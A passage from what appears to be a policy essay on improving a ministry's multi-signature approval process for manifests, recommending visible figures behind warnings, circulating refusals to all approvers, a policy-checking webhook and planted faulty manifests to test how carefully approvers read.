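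The summaries also reduced approval of a medium-risk token exchange from 73.1% to 51.0%. Several participants wanted to know why a request had received its rating. The ministry should therefore show the figures behind any warning. An approver can investigate "launchers used: down 77%", but is likely to just get used to seeing a red triangle.

A simple count of signatures also leaves out refusals and the reasons for them. If two approvers reject a manifest because the launchers have disappeared, the other three can still form a quorum without hearing about it. The signing software should send any refusal, with its reason, to all five approvers and hold the job until each signer has confirmed their decision.

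Software can still catch the crudest cases after three people have signed. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service checking transactions against preset policies might have stopped the Bybit theft. The ministry's webhook could reject any job that loses more than a tenth of the images of one vehicle type, unless the manifest lists the loss and the approvers have signed that line.

The ministry can also measure how carefully its approvers read. A few times a year, the inspector could prepare a manifest with a serious fault in it, such as the missing launchers, add its serial number to a list that the webhook always rejects, and send it to the approvers. If three of them sign it, the webhook still rejects it, and the ministry learns that they aren't reading the screen.
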